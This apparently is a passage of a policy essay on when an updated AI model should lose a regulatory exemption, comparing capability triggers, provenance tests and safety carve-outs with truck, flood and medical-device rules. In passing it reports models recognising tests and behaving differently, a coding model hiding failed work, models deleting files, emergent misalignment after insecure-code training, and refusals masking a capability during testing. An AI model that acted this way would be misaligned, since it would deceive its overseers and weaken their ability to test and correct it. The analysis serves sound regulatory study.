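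OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Before deploying a model the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests of whether it may have reached a higher risk tier. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, as it has done in the past. The trigger is the model's capability level, and the section on risk assessment doesn't define how large an update to a released model must be before OpenAI repeats the tests. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting an older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

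The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must explain in a report why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if something materially weakens that explanation, such as further post-training, access to new tools or more computing per answer. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

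The baseline under the Code is the developer's argument for releasing the model, so a wide range of changes, including new tools, can set off the trigger. Under the method that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, by contrast, new tools and better prompts don't count as modifying the model. But the Code's test, like EPA's test for routine repairs, sets no numerical threshold to plan around.

### How reliable are the tests?

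A test can't measure improvements beyond its hardest questions. If an exempt model already scores 97 percent, a far better successor might score only 99, so the improvement would look trivial. Harder questions would help, but Burden and colleagues want to tie each difficulty level to the share of people who can answer correctly, and confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would require testing about 100,000 people.

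A saturated test also can't establish that a model is *below* a danger line. Developers already find this hard. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate analysis of sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

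Random error is a bigger problem for change triggers. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose two versions each get about half of a 200-question test right. If their errors are independent, the gap between their scores could reach 10 percentage points in either direction by chance. If a lab tested a new version every day and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model's capabilities never changed.

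Another weakness of the sum distance is that it ignores the direction of each difference, so errors can't cancel out. If chance shifts each of the four levels by 0.1, an unchanged model appears to have moved by 0.4. A regulator would have to set the limit well above that, and a lab could then make real changes of the same size unnoticed.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in its review that some of its tests hadn't used basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, points out that the tests are meant to establish an upper bound.

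As MIRI's team acknowledged, a better prompt can also raise the score of an unchanged model. For a change trigger, testing the old and new versions with the same methods on the same day solves this problem, if the developer has kept the old version. For a level trigger, the higher score should count, because an attacker could find the better prompt too.

Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes.

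### Results arrive after the training

A developer can't test a model before it exists. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had "preliminary evidence" in August 2026 that Astra might be over the Critical threshold, but it took until September to confirm this with more tests. A capability-based trigger can therefore stop a lab from releasing an updated model without a licence, but the lab may already have spent heavily on the update, and somebody could steal the weights in the meantime.

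A regulator could rely on forecasts, as EPA does for emissions from power plants. Anthropic did something similar on 10 November 2026, when it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

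The two statements are compatible, but they show why a forecast would be an awkward modification trigger. Anthropic could strengthen its protections for the whole company without identifying a model that had crossed the threshold, but a regulator ending an exemption has to name the model that loses it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest looking for quantities that a developer knows in advance and that predict the change in behavior. They describe an experiment in which researchers would store the weights of several models at lower precision, at 8, 6 or 4 bits per weight, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If the number of bits predicted the change well, a regulator could set a limit in bits and skip most of the testing. Researchers could repeat this for each popular way of modifying a model, including fine-tuning and distillation.

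The results might be less regular for fine-tuning. Adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of training could have very different effects depending on its aim. The team also doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. The experiments could still help a regulator decide which updates to test first.

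### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether perplexity was a good measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki had suggested using it for shared limits on AI.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = the geometric mean of 1 ÷ p over the whole text

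If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens in a text, its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has some advantages as a modification trigger. A tester can run an exempt model and its successor on the same text, and a long text provides millions of predictions, so random error is small. Testers don't have to write new questions when models improve, and there is no pass mark or top score for a strong model to reach.

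Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is especially serious for a modification trigger. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so it lowers perplexity directly, but reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. If a perplexity limit decided when an exemption ended, a lab could put its whole budget into reinforcement learning and keep the exemption.

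An average over a broad text also hides narrow changes. If 1 percent of the test text is about hacking and an update halves the model's perplexity on that part, its perplexity on the whole text falls by only 0.7 percent. Perplexity may still suit OpenAI's purpose of limiting how quickly models become more capable in general. But to decide whether Astra was dangerous in one field, OpenAI tested the model's ability to hack.

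## When is a changed model still the same model?

Perplexity and the other capability tests compare a model with an earlier version, so someone must first decide which earlier model to use. Suppose a lab sells an exempt model called Atlas, then trains a new model from scratch and sells it under the same name. If the new Atlas scores about the same as the old one on every test, a capability-based trigger detects almost no change. But the new Atlas didn't exist when the rule took effect, so it was never exempt.

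A model can also change enormously and still reasonably count as the same model. Cursor's heavily retrained Composer 2.5, for instance, started from the weights of Kimi K2.5. A trigger based on the size of a modification can't work until the law specifies what is exempt. Air pollution law exempts a plant at a particular address, and aviation law exempts a design. A model has no address, and its developer can copy it, shrink it or blend it with other models.

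### Five ways to identify a model

1. **Identical weights.** Two models are the same if every number in their files is the same. Only this criterion guarantees that what a regulator knows about the old model still holds, since even a small training run can change how a model behaves. The drawback is that any retraining, however trivial, produces a different model.
2. **The same pre-training run.** Every model that descends from one pre-training run counts as the same model. This protects the large sunk cost on which Shavell's argument for grandfathering rests. But a developer could keep the exemption for as long as it went on building from the old run.
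3. **The same developer and product name.** Contracts and legal duties apply to companies and products, and a regulator can check a name without any technical skill. But a company can give the name to any model it likes.
4. **The same architecture.** This catches structural changes that a FLOP count misses. But two labs can train unrelated models with the same architecture.
5. **The same behavior.** People are at risk from what a model does, whatever its history. If a new file gives the same answers as the old one, treating the two differently protects nobody. But someone has to choose the questions and decide how much difference is too much.

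The EU's guidelines combine the second and third criteria, since they treat whatever the same developer builds on one pre-training run as one model.

### Six hard cases

In each of these cases, the developer of the exempt model does the work and sells the result under the old name, except that the distilled model gets a new name.

| Case | Identical weights | Same pre-training run | Same developer and name | Same architecture | Same behavior |
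|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy compressed to run on cheaper chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Exempt model after heavy reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exempt model merged with a newer one | No | Partly | Yes | Usually | Uncertain |
| Larger model started from the exempt model's weights | No | Partly | Yes | No | Probably not |
| New model distilled from the exempt one | No | No | No | Possibly | Partly |
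| Old product name that now points to a new model | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Probably not |

Requiring identical weights would end the exemption in all six cases, much as the "any modification" rule does for cigarettes. That seems too strict for the compressed copy, which does nearly the same things as the original.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case in which a model can descend from an exempt one but behave differently. The developer has reused its old investment, which is a reason to keep the exemption, but the new model may have abilities that nobody considered when granting the exemption.

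Merging two models usually means taking a weighted average of their weights, in any proportions the developer chooses. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a study of hidden identifying marks in models, tested merges in nine proportions, from 10 to 90 percent of the marked model. A law based on descent would have to specify whether 10 percent is enough. A simpler rule would exempt a merged model only if all its parents were exempt, so that a lab couldn't protect a new model by mixing in a little of an old one.

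Enlarging a model raises a similar problem. A lab could use the old weights as the starting point for a model ten times larger, then train it until hardly any of the original values were left.

To make the distilled model, the developer reused the old model's answers but none of its weights. If similar behavior were enough for a new model to inherit the exemption, a lab could keep the exemption indefinitely by training each new model to imitate the last.

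The product name alone is the weakest criterion, since a company like Cursor can replace the weights behind a product without changing its name.

### The choice depends on the rule

In the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about identity, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain, and somebody builds a second ship from the discarded planks. A museum that wants wood Theseus touched should take the second ship, but a harbor office that is owed fees should pursue the first, because it never stopped sailing.

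Rules for AI have different purposes too. If a rule limits what data a developer may use for pre-training, it makes sense to ask which pre-training run a model came from, because the developer can't change that data afterwards. If a rule requires tests for dangerous abilities, the model's behavior matters more. The same model could reasonably count as old under the first rule and new under the second.

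### New trucks with old engines

In American trucking, an old part has been able to bring its legal status into a new product. A glider kit is a new truck body with a frame, cab, front axle and brakes, but no engine. An assembler adds a used engine, transmission and rear axle, often from a damaged truck. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations*, the finished truck cost about 25 percent less than an ordinary new one.

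In the mid-2000s assemblers built a few hundred gliders a year, mostly to reuse good engines from wrecked trucks. EPA then cut permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides and particulate matter from new engines by at least 90 percent, in stages from 2007 to 2010. Glider production rose more than tenfold, and most gliders reportedly used engines from around 1998 to 2001, which had to meet only the older standards. In EPA's tests at highway speed, the gliders emitted about 43 times the nitrogen oxides and 55 times the particulate matter of recent trucks.

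The assemblers' trade representatives cited a Tennessee Tech University study that found rebuilt engines performed about as well as new ones. The university later asked EPA not to use the study while it investigated.

In 2016 EPA decided that a glider, a truck with an older engine in a new frame, was a new vehicle. Under the Clean Air Act, a vehicle is new until its title passes to an "ultimate purchaser", and EPA reasoned that nobody had owned the completed truck before. The act also treats an engine in a new vehicle as new, so a 1999 engine legally became new when an assembler installed it in a new frame.

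The rule is still in force, in the eCFR's *Glider kits and glider vehicles*. The engine must meet the pollutant standards for the year in which the assembler builds the truck. The rule makes exceptions for engines that are less than three years old, have run less than 100,000 miles or are still within their original useful life, which allows genuine salvage. Rebuilding an engine doesn't reset its age, so an engine built in 2003 and rebuilt in 2012 counts as 17 years old in a 2020 truck. The assembler has to prove that an exception applies.

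Small manufacturers that were already selling gliders in 2014 got a further exemption. The eCFR's *Interim provisions* let them keep using older engines in up to 300 trucks a year, or the most they built in any year from 2010 to 2014 if that is fewer.

A year later, under a new administration, EPA's *Repeal of Emission Requirements for Glider Vehicles, Glider Engines, and Glider Kits* (2017) proposed the opposite reading, that Congress had meant a "showroom new" vehicle made entirely of new parts. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Repeal of Requirements for Glider Vehicles* objected that a manufacturer could then escape the emission standards by putting one used part in an otherwise new truck. A rule that let a merged model inherit an exemption from any one of its parents would have the same weakness.

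EPA never completed the repeal. In July 2018 it announced that it would temporarily stop enforcing the production limits. A court blocked that decision within two weeks, and EPA withdrew it about a week later. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) removed the greenhouse gas standards for all trucks, including gliders, but kept the pollutant standards for their engines.

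By then the industry had mostly disappeared. According to Transport Topics' *The Glider Truck Is Gone, but Not Forgotten*, the industry had built as many as 10,000 trucks a year before the limits. Fitzgerald, the largest assembler, shrank from more than 200 employees to fewer than 10.

Other agencies used different tests for the same trucks. NHTSA, which sets vehicle safety standards, looks at where the main mechanical parts came from. FMCSA, which regulates truck drivers' hours, looked at the engine's model year, and the IRS, the tax authority, asked whether the work was a repair. Suppose that in 2018 an assembler fitted a new glider kit with the engine, transmission and drive axles of a single 1999 truck.

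| Agency | What decided the truck's status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Whether anyone had bought the completed truck before | New, so the engine had to meet 2018 standards unless the small-manufacturer exemption applied |
| NHTSA | Whether the engine, transmission and drive axles were used, with at least two from one vehicle | Old, so newer safety standards didn't apply |
| FMCSA | Whether the engine was from before model year 2000 | Old, so the driver didn't need an electronic log of working hours |
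| IRS | Whether the work repaired an existing truck for no more than 75 percent of a new one's price | Probably new, so the 12 percent sales tax applied |

EPA's test suits its purpose because it prevents a new truck from qualifying for old pollution limits by using an old engine. NHTSA's test is harder to defend. It exempted this truck from the 2015 requirement for electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers, but a truck can roll over whatever the age of its engine. A law that used architecture to decide whether a model needed new tests for dangerous abilities could have the same flaw.

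NHTSA treats a rebuilt trailer as old only if it has used running gear (the wheels, axles and related parts) from an existing trailer, it keeps that trailer's identification number, and the same party owns or leases it before and after the work. These conditions make it hard to sell an old trailer's status to somebody else. A rule for AI could similarly require both the same pre-training run and the same developer.

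### How to check where a model came from

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If even one weight changes, the code is completely different. When a rule takes effect, a developer could give the regulator the hash of each exempt model without handing over the weights. The developer couldn't then pass off a model it trained later as an exempt one. But a hash only identifies exact copies, so it can't distinguish a compressed version of an exempt model from another company's model.

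A regulator can test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. Two models trained from scratch normally start from different random weights, while light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes using a sample of the weights to verify lineage and identify which models were merged. The comparison should get harder after heavy training, and harder still for an enlarged model, whose weights may not line up with the original's.

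Other methods try to recover the family tree of a whole collection of published models. One, MoTHeR, uses simple features of the weights and worked very well on a collection researchers made for the purpose. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested it on a more difficult set of image models and found that subtle differences between child models were hard to detect.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which language models descend from which without using their weights, from the probabilities each model gives to the tokens of a text. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit some of that advantage. Suppose a lab fine-tunes model A on medical notes to make B, then fine-tunes B on contracts to make C. B and C should both predict the medical notes unusually well, but only C should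 predict the contracts unusually well, which suggests the order A, B, C. The method did better than the alternatives on a benchmark of 25 family trees.

The direction of descent matters because an exemption could pass from parent to child but not from child to parent. Many tests only establish that two models are related. *Stemma* (2026), for example, counts a pair as related if they are the same model or one derives from the other, so a positive result doesn't show which came first.

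### Tests that use only a model's answers

Sometimes a regulator can query a model over the internet but can't see its weights or output probabilities. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by checking whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those the test identified as derived really were, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would be 250 times bigger.

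These errors could be a much bigger problem in a search of everything on the internet. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 published models descend from an exempt one, and a test finds 85 percent of them but also wrongly identifies 1 percent of the others. It would produce 85 correct matches and 99 false ones. *SetPrint* (2026) therefore also measures how many derived models a test finds when it wrongly identifies no more than 1 percent of unrelated ones. On that measure, its method did better than the others it was compared with, all of which use only a model's answers and need no training.

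A regulator could also ask for a list of possible ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests for unusually similar models and sets them aside until it finds no more. At a 95 percent confidence level, the resulting list should contain every true relative at least 95 percent of the time. It could still include an unrelated model, so being on the list would be a reason to investigate, not proof of descent.

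Developers can make a model easier to trace by training a secret response into it as a mark. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that these marks survived compression, and that most survived fine-tuning on two public datasets. A mark could help a regulator identify a modified copy of an open-weight model. But it wouldn't show how much the copy had changed, since a model could keep the mark through training that made it far more dangerous.

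Much of this research is about catching people who hide where a model came from. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, which seriously limits its use for that purpose. A developer seeking an inherited exemption instead wants its model to look like a descendant. It might distill a new model from an exempt one so that their answers match, and the new model could then wrongly pass a test based on answers alone.

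The glider rule dealt with doubtful claims by putting the burden of proof on the assembler. A lab could meet a similar requirement with its saved weights and training logs, which a regulator could check by comparing the files directly. Meeting it would be much harder for a downstream modifier who downloaded an open-weight model from someone who had kept no records.

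## Should changes that improve safety leave the exemption intact?

Suppose a lab updates an exempt model only to stop it from helping people build biological weapons, and can prove from its training logs that the new model descends from the old one. If every change ends the exemption, the lab has a reason to delay the fix. But letting safety changes keep the exemption intact gives the lab a reason to call every update a safety change. Even an honest safety fix can make a model worse in some other way.

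Regulators of factories, flood-prone houses and medical devices have all tried to write a carve-out for safety work.

### Pollution controls that create pollution

Some pollution controls reduce one pollutant but produce another. Suppose a factory installs an incinerator that destroys 200 tons of solvent vapor a year but emits 50 tons of nitrogen oxides. The nitrogen oxides exceed the 40-ton threshold under New Source Review, so the owner may need a permit to install the incinerator.

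EPA tried to remove this "regulatory disincentive". In 1992 it exempted pollution-control projects at electric utilities, and in 2002 it adopted a similar exemption for industry in general. A project that cut one pollutant but raised another didn't count as a change if its net effect was "environmentally beneficial".

The D.C. Circuit struck down both exemptions in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA admitted that installing a pollution control is literally a change to the plant, but argued that Congress hadn't meant to cover it. The judges found no good evidence of that intent. Congress had rejected an early version of the law that would have excluded "pollution abatement facilities", and in 1990 it had written narrow exemptions, including one for clean coal technology. EPA also argued that it would be absurd to discourage pollution controls. The judges replied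 that Congress could reasonably have thought trade-offs between pollutants were too hard to measure, and so required a permit for any significant increase in emissions.

Legislators could write such an exemption into an AI law, but the measurement problem would remain. To decide whether the incinerator is good for the environment, someone has to weigh 200 tons of solvent against 50 tons of nitrogen oxides. Weighing a model's new refusals to discuss pathogens against a small gain in its hacking skill would be even harder.

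The court upheld another rule that makes it easier to add cleaner equipment. An owner can accept a ten-year cap on the whole plant's emissions of a pollutant, equal to its baseline emissions plus the amount that normally counts as significant. As long as emissions stay below the cap, the owner can change the plant for any reason without New Source Review. If the factory's baseline was 300 tons of nitrogen oxides, its cap would be 340 tons. The incinerator would bring the total to 350, so the owner would have to cut 10 tons elsewhere in the plant.

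In return, the owner has to monitor emissions with an approved system and report every six months. EPA tested similar permits in six pilot projects, and the participants cut their emissions to between 27 and 83 percent below their caps. The pilots only partly tested the 2002 rule because they used shorter baseline periods and permit terms.

The judges rejected a looser rule called the "Clean Unit", which would have let an owner who had installed state-of-the-art controls in the previous ten years make changes without a permit, even if they raised the plant's actual emissions. The equivalent for AI would be to let a lab skip tests of its updates because it had once installed good safeguards.

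### Only the minimum repair

The flood program's exception for safety work is much narrower. FEMA's *Making Substantial Improvement and Substantial Damage Determinations* (2013) sets three conditions for leaving a cost out of the 50 percent calculation:

1. A local official has confirmed that the problem violates a health, sanitary or safety code, normally by issuing a citation.
2. The building has an actual violation and doesn't just fall short of today's standards. Poor insulation isn't a safety violation, so the cost of adding insulation counts.
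3. The work is the minimum needed to correct the violation. If a restaurant owner repairs failing plumbing and adds a second bathroom, the new bathroom counts.

FEMA warns officials about an owner who renovates a whole house with dangerous wiring and excludes all the electrical work from the project's cost, including extra outlets and a better electrical panel. Suppose the house is worth $200,000 and the renovation costs $125,000, including $40,000 of electrical work, of which only $12,000 corrects the violation. The owner would calculate the project's cost as 42.5 percent of the house's value. FEMA's method excludes only the $12,000, which raises the figure to 56.5 percent, so the house has to meet the current flood rules.

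Owners can't easily disguise a renovation as a safety repair, because someone else has confirmed the problem and a contractor can price each part of the job separately. An AI rule could likewise require a regulator or an outside tester to confirm a flaw before the lab fixes it. Separate pricing doesn't work as well for AI, because a training run can't be itemized like a building job.

The flood rule doesn't exempt partial improvements either. If an owner raises a house but leaves it below the expected flood level, the cost counts toward the 50 percent. That may discourage people who can't afford to raise it higher from raising it at all.

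### Security patches for medical devices

Under medical device law, a change meant to make a device significantly safer usually needs a new review. The maker of a heart monitor can't skip FDA review by saying that its new alarm will save lives, because the alarm might not work. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) describes two kinds of fix that usually don't need a new review.

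The first is a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity. The guidance gives the example of a company that encrypts a device's settings file and requires remote users to enter a passcode. The company has to check the patch for side effects and, if it finds any, put the patch through the ordinary test. FDA tells manufacturers they can always update a device for cybersecurity. A slow review would leave the device open to attack.

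The second is a change that only returns the device to its FDA-cleared specification. In one example, laboratory software misread a barcode containing an invalid character, so that "12345%678" became "12345" and a patient could receive someone else's results. The cleared specification already defined how to handle invalid characters, so the company could fix the error and keep a record.

The guidance treats two other bugs differently, although both caused new records to merge with old ones. One was a coding error, which the company could simply fix. The other came from a mistake in the written requirement, so the company had to change the specification and continue through the test. The exception covers making a device work as the FDA approved it, but not improving on that.

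A company can't use the exception to loosen a safeguard. For example, a surgical robot might stop moving when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer raises that amount to reduce false alarms, it needs a new 510(k) even if its own analysis finds the new setting safe, because it has changed a control that prevents serious injury. An AI developer makes a similar change when it relaxes a filter that blocks too many harmless questions.

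If a company makes several changes at once, it can release the exempt ones immediately, as long as they work independently of any change that needs review. This prevents a large upgrade from delaying a patch, and the upgrade still needs review. As with other device changes, though, the company itself decides whether its patch is exempt.

### Which changes to a model would qualify?

A carve-out for AI models would have to deal with at least four kinds of change:

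| Change | Intended benefit | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model turns down dangerous requests | It refuses harmless requests too, or gets worse at unrelated tasks |
| Unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge) | The model can no longer explain how to make a weapon | It also loses knowledge that doctors or researchers need |
| Fixing misbehavior | The model stops deleting files or hiding its mistakes | It becomes more reliable at harmful tasks as well |
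| A stronger filter outside the weights | A separate program blocks dangerous requests or answers | It blocks harmless ones too |

The filter is the easiest case because the developer doesn't touch the weights, so a regulator can confirm with a hash that the model file is unchanged. But a developer can remove a filter as easily as it added one, so the carve-out should cover only changes that make the filter stricter. For refusal training, too, it should cover only changes that strengthen refusals, since a lab could otherwise undo the training and argue that the model had merely returned to its exempt state.

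Fixes for misbehavior are the hardest to classify. If a coding model often stops halfway through a long task and hides the failure, a lab could reasonably describe training it to finish the job as a safety improvement. But the same training would also make the model more useful to an attacker trying to break into a company's network.

### Can training improve safety and leave the rest alone?

Higher safety scores are poor evidence that an update improves only safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on standard tests into a general capability score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many tracked it closely, so a lab could make a model generally more capable and present its higher safety scores as a safety improvement. These are correlations across models, though, so they don't prove that any particular kind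 of safety training adds capability.

Unlearning provides better evidence that a developer can reduce one ability and keep the others. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, then trained a model with 7 billion weights to unlearn that knowledge. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

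Unlearning may leave the knowledge in the model, though. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost and tested them on other lost facts. This recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy. Unlearning is therefore a weak reason to treat an open-weight model more leniently, since anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

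Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave answers hostile to people about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A regulator therefore can't judge an update just by the task it was meant to teach, because two training sets with much the same code can have very different results.

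That experiment used harmful training data, so it doesn't show that safety training usually goes wrong. The small program that Thomson Reuters ran to adjust its model's values is a closer parallel. It made the model more politically neutral but less robust, a trade-off like the incinerator's.

### Four ways to write the exception

Whether safety changes need a carve-out depends on what ends the exemption. Safety training often uses little compute, so a compute trigger would not cover much of it. A carve-out matters more if any change ends the exemption, or if the trigger counts losses of ability as well as gains, since unlearning would then count as a change.

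A legislator could define exempt safety work by its purpose, by the training method, by its measured result or by advance approval. These are the likely outcomes for four updates to an exempt model:

| Update | Purpose | Method | Measured result | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with no side effects | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt once approved |
| Programming practice that the lab calls a reliability fix, and that improves hacking | Exempt | Counts as a change | Counts as a change | Depends on the reviewer |
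| Refusal training that makes the model easier to trick | Exempt | Exempt | Counts if the tests cover trickery | Depends on the reviewer |
| Urgent fix that uses a new training technique | Exempt | Counts as a change | Exempt if it passes | Has to wait |

A purpose test is the easiest to abuse because the lab describes its own purpose. It would work better with the flood program's conditions, which would let the lab claim the exception only for a flaw that someone else had confirmed, and only for the smallest training run that fixed it.

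A list of approved methods is easier to check, because inspectors can compare it with the training code. But a lab can use the same method for different purposes. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to refuse a request for malware or to write better malware, depending on what the developer rewards.

Scher and colleagues combine a list with advance approval. Under their draft agreement, a technical body decides on exceptions to the training limits. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist, and no new algorithms. A safety technique invented later would have to wait for the body's approval. That makes sense in an agreement designed to stop AI from advancing, because a new technique might also make models more capable. In an ordinary licensing law, the delay could leave a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of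 people use.

A measured-result test works like the cap on a plant's emissions. The lab can make any update as long as dangerous abilities don't rise above the exempt model's level by more than a small margin. Nobody has to decide what the lab intended. The test should also limit how far other safety results can fall, because the Thomson Reuters program might have passed a test that measured only capability gains.

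The margin can't be smaller than the random error in the tests. If both versions get about half the questions right and their errors are independent, the difference that chance alone could produce is about:

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ number of questions)

The lab would need about 4,800 questions for a margin of 2 percentage points. That number is practical for multiple-choice questions graded by computer, but much less practical for tests in which a model spends hours trying to break into a network.

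Refusal training can also distort the result. Suppose a lab trains a model to be better at hacking and, in the same update, to refuse questions about hacking. The model would refuse the test questions and appear to have lost the skill. Testers would need to use a version without the refusals or get around them as an attacker would.

Advance approval would catch some of these problems, because a reviewer could ask why an update included hacking exercises. But advance approval is too slow for urgent fixes unless the regulator approves a class of changes in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change plans. Reviewers could also put the burden of proof on the lab, as the FAA does when a manufacturer argues that meeting a newer rule wouldn't contribute materially to safety.

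For an urgent fix, a regulator could let the lab release the update first and run the tests within a set number of days. If the update failed them, the lab would have to withdraw it and either find another fix or apply for a licence. This would work only if the model runs on the lab's own computers.
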